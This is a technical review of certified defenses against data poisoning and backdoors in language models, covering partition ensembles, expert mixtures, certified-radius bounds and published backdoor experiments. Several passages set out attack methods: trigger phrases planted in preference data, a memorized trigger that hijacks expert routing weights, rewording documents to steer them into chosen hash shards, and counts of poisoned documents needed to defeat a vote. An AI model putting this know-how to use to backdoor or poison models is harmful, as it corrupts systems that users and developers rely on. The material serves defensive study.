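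Using five existing backbones takes far less computation than pretraining 500 new ones. Adapters in every layer already require a separate pass through a backbone for each vote, so spreading them over five models of the same size adds almost no computation. Storing five sets of weights takes more space, about 10 gigabytes instead of 2 for models with 1 billion parameters. Linear probes need five backbone passes per input instead of one. Models with different tokenizers can't easily vote on single tokens, so the method is best suited to class labels, names of tools and other short answers from a fixed list.

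## Language models assembled from separately trained experts

Spreading adapters over several backbones limits the damage from one poisoned backbone, but only if the backbones learned from separate data. Some language model developers already divide training text among separate models, called experts, to reduce communication between GPUs or to let organizations contribute private data without sharing it. These designs resemble a partition ensemble closely enough that some might support a certificate, although their developers did not intend them as poisoning defenses.

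### Branch-Train-Merge

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) sorts text into domains by source, such as court opinions or computer science papers. It first trains an ordinary language model, the seed model, on a mixed corpus, then copies the model's weights once for each domain (the "branch" step). Each copy continues training on its own domain, with no communication between copies. The method merges the resulting experts by either combining their predictions or averaging their weights.

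When the experts' predictions are combined, the probability of the next token y after the text x is

p(y | x) = Σ w_j(x) × p_j(y | x),

where p_j is the prediction of expert j and the weights w_j(x) add up to 1. Branch-Train-Merge sets the weights with Bayes' rule, so an expert gets more weight if it gave a high probability to the text so far. Averaging instead produces a single model of the original size, which takes no more computation to run than the seed model.

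The ensemble of eight 1.3-billion-parameter experts had an average perplexity (lower is better) of 14.6 on 16 domains, eight of them absent from training. A single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of updates scored 16.3. On the eight training domains, the ensemble scored 13.0, the averaged model 13.4, and the single model 14.2.

The largest version has 64 experts and 22.4 billion parameters in total. Li and colleagues added the experts in four batches and started each new expert from a weighted average of the existing ones. Training took 2,565 GPU hours. The ensemble performed about as well as a single model with 1.3 billion parameters that took 6,144 GPU hours to train, which the paper rounds to 2.5 times the compute.

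### What later designs share between experts

*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li et al., 2023) replaced the source labels with automatic clusters. Its method, c-BTM, groups documents that use similar words and trains one expert per group, starting from the public model OPT. Each expert's weight depends on how close the preceding text is to the center of that expert's cluster. With 16 experts of 1.3 billion parameters, four of them active at a time, c-BTM matched a single 6.7-billion-parameter model that took 3.5 times as much training compute.

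Branch-Train-MiX, by Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), merges the experts into one network. The team trained copies of Llama-2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original model as a fourth expert. Each layer of the merged network contains the feedforward parts of all four, and a small trained component called a router picks two of them for each token. The remaining weights, including those in the attention parts that pass information between tokens, are averaged across the four models. The team then trained the whole network on another 80 billion tokens of text from all domains. It averaged 47.9 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.4 percent for a system that only combined the same experts' predictions.

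FlexOlmo, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), is for organizations that can't share their data. Each data owner downloads the same public model, freezes it, and trains only an expert, which is a new set of feedforward layers, and a short vector that the router uses to select it. The experts can then be combined into one network without joint training. With seven such experts, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4.

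| Design | Shared by all experts | Where the experts combine | Joint training afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, ensemble | Seed model | Output probabilities | None |
| Branch-Train-Merge, averaged | Seed model | Model weights | None |
| c-BTM | Seed model and cluster centers | Output probabilities | None |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Seed model, attention weights and router | Inside each layer | 80 billion tokens from all domains |
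| FlexOlmo | Frozen public model | Inside each layer | Optional tuning of the router |

### Does one document affect only one expert?

A partition certificate requires that a poisoned document reach only one expert and that one expert have a limited effect on the output.

The proof doesn't require random shards, so a developer can assign documents by source or topic, as long as a fixed rule assigns each document without regard to the others. In c-BTM, the rule depends on the data. Gururangan and colleagues calculated the cluster centers from about 384,000 web documents, and changing one of those could shift a center and move other documents to different experts. Calculating the centers from trusted text would fix this. Sorting by source has a different weakness, because sources overlap. The 64-domain corpus includes three general or news collections from the web (C4, RealNews and OpenWebText),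 so one news article could reach three experts.

All four designs also start from a shared model, or seed, and a poisoned seed can affect every expert, as a poisoned backbone can affect every adapter. But Branch-Train-Merge depends only partly on its seed. When Li and colleagues started eight 1.3-billion-parameter experts from random weights, perplexity rose from 14.6 to 15.6, still better than the single model's 16.3. In a test with 125-million-parameter experts, even a seed trained only on JavaScript code gave a perplexity of 22.0, compared with 20.0 for a seed trained on all eight domains and 22.7 for a single model. A developer could therefore train the seed on a small trusted corpus, or do without a seed. These tests used only eight experts, though, and hundreds of experts with less data each would probably depend more on the seed.

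The 64-expert version also starts the 56 experts added later from averaged weights of earlier experts, so poison in any of the first eight domains can pass into them.

Joint training removes the separation between experts. In Branch-Train-MiX, every domain's text helps train the router and the attention weights. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried freezing the experts' feedforward parts during joint training, which barely changed the scores. A poisoned document could still change the shared parts, however. They introduced joint training partly because an ensemble of separate models can't be fine-tuned as one model to follow instructions. A developer who wants to keep the experts separate would have to divide the instruction data among them too.

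Averaging the experts' weights keeps their training data separate but doesn't limit how much one expert can change the combined model. The proof has to hold whatever weights a poisoned expert has. If that expert counts for 1/64 of the average, making its weights 64 times as large cancels the dilution. Averaging output probabilities instead limits each expert's influence, because no probability can exceed 1.

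FlexOlmo has a similar problem, even though each owner trains separately. It combines its experts' outputs inside the layers, where the output values have no upper limit, and later layers process the result further. Each owner also supplies the numbers that determine how often the router picks their expert. Only the designs that combine output probabilities, Branch-Train-Merge ensembles and c-BTM, allow a simple bound on an expert's influence.

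### Random splits and domain splits

In an ordinary partition ensemble, a hash spreads every subject over all the shards, so every base model has some chance of answering correctly and the correct answer can win the vote by a large margin. Li and colleagues tested this kind of split by pooling their eight domains, dividing the text at random, and repeating the procedure. The table gives the average perplexity on all 16 domains.

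| Parameters per model | Single model | Eight random splits | Eight domains, no seed | Eight domains, with seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 18.9 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

At every size, the random ensemble did worse than a single model, although it had eight times as many parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained on random splits make the same mistakes, which combining the models can't correct. Gururangan and colleagues also found that topic clusters strongly outperformed random ones.

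At 1.3 billion parameters, the random split raised the loss by about 0.15 compared with the single model. An ensemble that met the conditions of the proof would probably raise the loss more, because half of the training in this experiment went into a seed model trained on text from every part of the data.

Domain experts predict text better because the most relevant expert can outweigh the others. If all experts had equal votes, most votes would come from models trained on little text about the subject, and the winning prediction would usually lead by a small margin.

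A developer could combine the two approaches by sorting text into domains and then hashing each domain into shards. A fixed router would choose the domain for each prompt, and only that domain's experts would vote. To certify an answer against 250 documents, each domain would need at least 501 experts, for a total of at least 8,016 across 16 domains. Only 501 would run for each prompt, but each expert would be trained on just 1/501 of the text in its domain, no more than with ordinary hashing.

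### How far one expert can move a token

Suppose the weights are fixed and an attacker replaces expert j with any other model. The probability of a token y then changes by w_j × (p′_j(y | x) − p_j(y | x)). Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the change is at most w_j. If the attacker takes probability from the leading token and gives it to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by at most 2w_j. The leading token therefore stays in front if

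p(y₁ | x) − p(y₂ | x) > 2 × (sum of the weights of the poisoned experts).

If each document reaches only one expert, the certified radius is the largest r for which this condition holds when the r experts with the largest weights are poisoned. When all k weights are equal and each expert puts all its probability on one token, it is the usual vote-margin condition.

Suppose an agent's next token is "read" with probability 0.85 and "delete" with probability 0.05, a lead of 0.80. With eight equally weighted experts, each poisoned expert can reduce the lead by at most 0.25, twice its weight of 0.125. Three poisoned experts can reduce the lead to 0.05 and four could reverse it, so the radius is 3.

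Routed weights are much less even. For files in TeX, a typesetting language, the 64-expert model gave an average weight of 0.64 to the expert trained on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The Markdown and HTML experts got 0.22 and 0.05. Suppose a model with eight experts has these three weights and divides the remaining 0.09 among the other five. An attacker who controls the leading expert can give "delete" a probability of at least 0.64, so it wins. The radius is therefore 0, as it is whenever one expert has at least half the weight, however large the lead.

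| Experts and weights | Largest weights | Radius with a lead of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 equal | 0.125 each | 3 |
| 8 routed, weights as for TeX | 0.64, 0.22, 0.05 | 0 |
| 64 equal | 0.016 each | 25 |
| 64 routed, weights as for congressional bills | 0.21, 0.13, 0.11 | 2 |

The table uses the same lead in every row to isolate the effect of the weights. In practice, equal weights would usually make the lead smaller.

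In the TeX example, an attacker who poisoned all seven other experts at once would shrink the lead by at most 0.72, and "read" would still win. A developer who trusts the Stack Exchange data could therefore certify this token against any amount of poison in the rest of the corpus, a guarantee that the radius does not capture.

Running only a few experts saves computation but lowers the largest possible radius. If m experts are active, the r largest weights add up to at least r/m, and the lead can't exceed 1, so r must be less than m/2. The radius is therefore at most 0 with two active experts, 1 with four and 3 with eight. c-BTM performed about as well with two or four active experts as with all of them, and the 64-expert model lost almost no performance with eight.

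The same bound applies if the model samples its tokens at random. One poisoned expert with a weight of w can add at most w to the probability of each token in a harmful sentence. If eight experts have equal weights and the clean ones give almost no probability to any token of a ten-token sentence, the probability of the whole sentence is at most 0.125¹⁰, or about one in a billion. If the poisoned expert has a weight of 0.64 instead, the limit is 1.2 percent. The real limits are looser, because clean experts often give the later words of a sentence substantial probability once the first few are in place, and an attacker may accept many different wordings.

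### Poison that changes the weights

These calculations all assume that poisoning an expert doesn't change its weight. In Branch-Train-Merge it can, because the weights depend on how well each expert predicts the text so far. Suppose eight experts start with equal weights, one of them is poisoned, and the prompt contains a ten-token trigger. The clean experts give each trigger token a probability of 1 percent, while the poisoned expert has memorized the trigger and gives each token 50 percent. Bayes' rule then multiplies the poisoned expert's weight, relative to each clean expert's, by 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Its weight rises from 0.125 to practically 1, and it alone determines the next token.

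The weights in c-BTM depend on the prompt and the cluster centers but not on the experts' predictions. If the centers come from trusted text, poisoned training data can't change the weights for a given prompt. An attacker can still choose a trigger made of words typical of the poisoned cluster, so that prompts containing it go to the poisoned expert. The certificate remains valid because it uses each prompt's own weights, but the radius may be 0 for such a prompt.

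*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data can tie the routing inside a mixture-of-experts model to a trigger.

### Limiting one data owner's influence

Expert mixtures are better suited to certifying against a few dishonest data owners than against hundreds of scattered poisoned documents. If each owner's data trains exactly one expert, the certified radius is measured in owners, regardless of how many poisoned documents each one supplies.

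This works only if the developer limits the weights. Suppose eight owners contribute one expert each and no weight can exceed 0.2. With a lead of 0.80, one dishonest owner can reduce the lead to 0.40, and a second could reduce it to zero, so the certificate covers one dishonest owner. The cap would make the mixture less accurate on specialized text. In the worst case, only one expert predicts the right token, and the mixture gives that token a fifth of the probability that the expert alone would give it.

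There is little evidence on how much a cap would reduce accuracy, but Li and colleagues tried equal weights when averaging the parameters of their 1.3-billion-parameter experts. Perplexity on the training domains was 18.0, compared with 13.4 for weights based on relevance. Combining predictions with equal weights might do less damage, because averaging parameters can break a model in ways that averaging predictions can't.

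### Removing a poisoned expert

If an owner's data turns out to be poisoned, the developer can delete that owner's expert without retraining the others. The remaining model is identical to one that never used the data, as long as nothing else in the model depended on that data. Li and colleagues state this condition for the seed model, but it also applies to the cluster centers, the router, and any expert initialized from the deleted one.

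The 64-expert version shows that a developer can easily break this condition. Its seed model was trained on the first eight domains, so deleting one of their experts leaves traces of its data in the seed and in every other expert. The data used to train the second and third batches also influenced later experts. Only experts in the last batch can be deleted without leaving such traces, and copies of their training documents may still appear in other domains.

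Deletion also discards everything the expert learned from clean data. In Li and colleagues' test with eight 125-million-parameter experts, removing the expert for a domain raised the average perplexity on that domain from 17.2 to 26.6. When the seed model was trained only on JavaScript, perplexity rose from 19.2 to 32.8, probably because the other experts had learned less about the missing subject. Shi and colleagues found that removing the news expert from FlexOlmo lowered the quality of generated news articles but had little effect on unrelated tasks. A developer who can identify the poisoned documents could instead retrain the affected expert without them.

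Exact removal helps a developer recover from an attack, but it doesn't certify a model against undetected poison. Mixing the experts' output probabilities can make the poison easier to trace, because the probability of each token is a sum with one term per expert. A developer investigating a harmful answer can see which expert contributed most to it and search that expert's data first.

### The closest published certificates

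No published work appears to certify a language model assembled from separately trained experts. Ghitu and Wicker mention none in their review of earlier defenses.

The closest precedent is probably a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues, which Ghitu and Wicker describe. It protects models that look up documents before answering. The model predicts the next token separately from each retrieved passage. The method then combines these probabilities and outputs a token only if its lead is large enough. The guarantee covers corrupted passages, not poisoned training data, but limiting each passage's influence on the lead works much like limiting each expert's. To apply the idea to c-BTM, a developer would need trusted text for the seed model and cluster centers, deterministic training, and a cap on the weight given to each expert. An experiment would then have to measure how often the lead is large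 enough to withstand even one poisoned expert.

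## Protection beyond the certified radius

An answer with a certified radius of 250 is safe against any 250 inserted documents, but the certificate does not imply that 251 would change it. The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) assumes that a single poisoned example in a base model's shard lets the attacker choose that model's vote. Real models are usually harder to corrupt. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that poison in a shard may do little harm, depending on the model's task.

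### Backdoor tests on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi attacked their ImageNet ensembles with a backdoor. They pasted a black square onto the center of randomly chosen training images and relabeled them as one target class. After training, they pasted the square onto all 50,000 validation images and counted how many the ensemble assigned to the target class. The square covered either 16 by 16 pixels of a 64-by-64 image or a single pixel.

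| Square | Poisoned images | Success, single model | Success, 4 shards | Success, 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 22.51% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 83.50% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.08% | 99.00% |
| One pixel | 384 | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 2.13% |

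With 16 shards, the certificate covers at most eight changes, or four edited images, so even the smallest attack was eight times the certified limit. Voting still reduced the success of the attack that used 32 images with the large square by more than two thirds, and it almost eliminated the one-pixel backdoor. But it gave almost no protection against 1,281 or more images with the large square. At 1,281, each shard contained about 80 of them, which was apparently enough for nearly every base model to learn the backdoor.

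The protection also came at a high price, since the 16-shard ensemble classifies only 18.29 percent of clean images correctly.

### Poisoning overfitting

Random poison makes up about the same percentage of each shard as of the whole dataset, so partitioning helps only if a smaller dataset with the same percentage of poison produces a weaker backdoor. Otherwise, every base model would learn the backdoor as well as a single model trained on all the data, and voting wouldn't help. Wang and Feizi call this weakening poisoning overfitting. A network that trains on only a few poisoned images can memorize them individually without learning the general rule that a black square means the target class, so the square has little effect on new images.

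The one-pixel results fit this explanation well when they are sorted by the number of poisoned images per shard.

| Poisoned images per shard | Shards (k) | Images per shard | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 16 | 80,000 | 2.13% |
| 427 | 3 | 427,000 | 15.45% |
| 427 | 9 | 142,000 | 16.93% |
| 549 | 7 | 183,000 | 29.08% |
| 961 | 4 | 320,000 | 66.90% |
| 1,281 | 1 | 1,281,000 | 67.36% |
| 1,281 | 3 | 427,000 | 75.04% |

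With 427 poisoned images per shard, the attack succeeded about equally often whether the shard had 142,000 images or 427,000. For this backdoor, the number of poisoned images mattered much more than the percentage of the shard they made up.

With the large square, however, the attack needed fewer poisoned images per shard when the shards were smaller. Eight per shard produced a success rate of 56.86 percent with four shards and 83.50 percent with 16. Part of the reason may be that the base models in the larger ensemble are less accurate and scatter their votes over many of the 1,000 classes, so a few backdoored models can decide the ensemble's prediction.

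Suppose an attacker needs c poisoned examples to backdoor a single model. If each of the k base models also requires c examples, corrupting half of them takes about ck/2. If the attacker instead needs to poison the same percentage of each base model's smaller shard, each requires only c/k examples, and corrupting half of the models takes c/2. Partitioning would then make the attack easier, provided the attacker could concentrate the poison in half of the shards. Partitioning therefore helps most when the required number of poisoned examples is nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found, although that finding is bad for the security of a single large model.

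Poisoning overfitting depends on the attack as well as the model. Wang and Feizi tested only simple black squares, and they suggest that attackers could design poison that avoids this overfitting.

### Poisoned preferences in language models

Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack on preference training. They altered the preferred responses in 10 percent of the HH-RLHF dataset to mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured success by how much more often the model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

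The experiments tested the attack on three models, with four targets and two sampling temperatures. Success rates for single models ranged from 1.33 to 48.9 percent. With 20 shards and a vote on each token, the rate fell in all 24 cases and never exceeded 5.73 percent. The certificate guarantees nothing here, because it covers at most ten changes and every shard contained many poisoned pairs.

This result has at least two possible explanations. One is that the base models may have learned the backdoor less well. Each trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 100 steps in both cases. But with OLMo-1B's batch size of 80, 250 steps still include about 2,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats.

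Voting could also have suppressed the backdoor even if every base model had learned it fully. If 20 models each choose between "Tesla" and one other word, and each independently picks "Tesla" 30 percent of the time, "Tesla" gets a majority only about 2 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it gets a majority about 95 percent of the time. Voting therefore suppresses behavior that most models show only occasionally and strengthens behavior that they usually show. None of the attacks on single models succeeded as much as 50 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how the ensemble would handle a stronger backdoor. Measuring the backdoor's success rate in each base model separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

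Narang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, varying how many were corrupted by training on harmful medical advice, and combined them with a rule that scores each token by its third-highest probability among the four. Bad advice appeared in 1 of 80 answers with one corrupted model, 13 with two and 36 with three. The rule is meant to require support from three models, but two corrupted models were enough to produce some bad advice, perhaps because the clean models also gave some probability to the same words.

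### How many documents could defeat 501 base models

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining data of a partitioned language model, but existing results allow a rough estimate. In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to backdoor a single model of any size tested. If each of 501 base models also needed 250, an attacker who wanted to control a majority would need

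251 × 250 = 62,750

documents, or roughly 63,000. That is about 250 times as many as the certificate can cover.

This figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest models Souly and colleagues tested had 600 million parameters, while splitting their 13-billion-parameter model into 501 parts gives base models with only 26 million. In a shard of 519 million tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.08 percent of the tokens, 23 times their share in the 600-million-parameter experiment. The ImageNet results with the large square suggest that fewer documents might then be enough. But Hu and colleagues found that smaller language models retained less of a backdoor, so backdooring very small ones might take more documents.

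The experiments also did not test any number of documents between 100 and 250. If just over 100 are enough for each model, the estimate falls to about 25,000.

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the estimate requires less extrapolation, because base models with 1.5 billion parameters are within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The effect of the vote would still be untested.

An attacker may not need a majority of the votes. Suppose that, before an attack, the models divide their votes evenly among five suitable next words, giving each about 100. Corrupting 85 models would take about 21,000 documents and would leave each of those words with about 83 votes, so the attacker's word would win with 85. Ensembles that write free text are therefore probably easier to defeat than ensembles that choose from a short list.

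Whether 63,000 documents is a serious obstacle depends on how the attacker gets them into the corpus. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would have to comment on about 48 million pages to insert that many, compared with 190,000 pages for 250 documents. An attacker who owns a website could instead publish 63,000 pages on it.

Assigning pages to shards by web domain would stop that attacker, but it would also remove most of the protection beyond the certificate. The proof assumes that one poisoned domain is enough to corrupt a base model, and this may well be true, because an attacker can fill each domain with hundreds of poisoned pages. A unanimous vote of 501 models is certified against 250 poisoned domains, but 251 domains filled this way could defeat it.

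### Attackers who choose the shard

The estimate of 63,000 assumes the attacker can place exactly 250 documents in each of 251 shards. This is easy if the attacker knows the hash function. The attacker writes a document, calculates its shard, and keeps changing words until the document falls in the intended shard. Each attempt has a 1 in 501 chance of success, so a document needs about 500 attempts on average, which a computer can make almost instantly.

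Without this control, 63,000 documents would spread over all 501 shards, about 125 in each, which is close to the 100 that failed in the experiments. The attacker would need about 125,000 documents for half of the shards to receive at least 250 each.

Steering helps the attacker even more when the vote is close. If the attacker has to corrupt only ten models and each needs at least 250 documents, steering reduces the total to 2,500. Without it, the attacker would have to insert about 110,000 documents before ten shards received 250 each by chance.

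Steering can't break the certificate, which already assumes the worst placement. A secret hash only adds protection beyond the certified radius.

With the pixel-sum hash of Levine and Feizi, an attacker can choose which partition an image falls into by brightening a few pixels. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel value by a random weight, sum the results, and take the remainder after dividing by a large prime. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't calculate an image's partition. For text, a developer could use a cryptographic hash with a secret key. Choosing the key after collecting the data would prevent anyone from crafting documents to fall into particular partitions.

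Keeping the hash secret helps less when the developer hashes by domain. The attacker doesn't know which shard a domain will go to, but does know that all its pages will go to the same one. An attacker who knew the hash could pick 251 domain names that go to different shards. If the hash is secret, some domains would share a shard, so the attacker would need about 350 to reach 251 shards.

Hashing gives no protection if each contributor has a separate model, as in the method of Narang and colleagues. They warn that one person posing as several sources can create false agreement, and they haven't tested attackers who adapt their data to the voting rule.

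### Proving that a base model can withstand more

A certificate could soundly assume more than one poisoned example per base model if the developer could prove how many each model withstands. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, show how to use such proofs. Suppose changing the vote of base model s provably takes at least c_s inserted or removed examples, and overturning the result takes q changed votes. The cheapest attack targets the q models with the smallest values of c_s. With the models sorted by these values, the certified radius is

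r = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_q − 1.

For a unanimous vote of 501 models, q is 251. If every c_s is 1, r is 250, as before, but it rises to 501 if every c_s is 2.

Failed attacks can't establish these values. To show that c_s is at least 250, the developer would have to prove that no set of 249 inserted or removed documents changes the model's vote, including documents nobody has thought of. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have such a proof for changed labels in infinitely wide networks. For inserted and removed examples, Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient method for models in general.

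Nearest-neighbor methods have efficient proofs, but partitioning the data roughly halves their certified radius. If the data is split among k such models, each can withstand only about 1/k as many changes as a single model trained on all the data, and an attacker needs to corrupt only half of the models.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also propose a method that works for any deterministic model. The developer trains a base model on its full shard, then once more for each example, leaving that example out. If all these models cast the same vote, removing any one example can't change it, so c_s is at least 2 for removals. This covers an attacker who has only added examples, because removing them restores the clean data. It doesn't cover edited examples, because removing the edited version doesn't restore the original.

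Doubling the number of shards would also roughly double the radius, but it would leave each model with half as much data, whereas each leave-one-out model loses only one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on tables of up to 308,000 rows, using models that are quick to retrain. Combined with overlapping shards, the method certified half the predictions on two small datasets against changes to up to 1 percent of the training data.

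The method takes too much computation for language models. In the tool-calling experiment of Ghitu and Wicker, leaving out each example in turn would require another 50,000 adapters, or about eight days of training on one GPU. The training is feasible, but every adapter would also have to process each request, which would take about four hours instead of 150 seconds. For pretraining, a shard of 519 million tokens might contain half a million documents, and the developer would have to retrain the shard's base model once for each document.

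Better proofs might reduce the computation, but the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues would still limit the number of poisoned examples tolerated. For a task that takes n clean examples to learn, it implies that a shard of N/k examples can tolerate at most about N/(kn) poisoned ones, so half of the shards together can tolerate about N/(2n), whatever the value of k. Stronger proofs would mainly let the developer use fewer, larger shards and so lose less accuracy.

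If the developer has already split the data as finely as learning allows, N/n is about equal to the number of shards. According to the conjecture, some attack on 501 such shards would then succeed with on the order of 501 documents, even if the known attack takes 63,000, and no certificate could cover most of the gap between the two.
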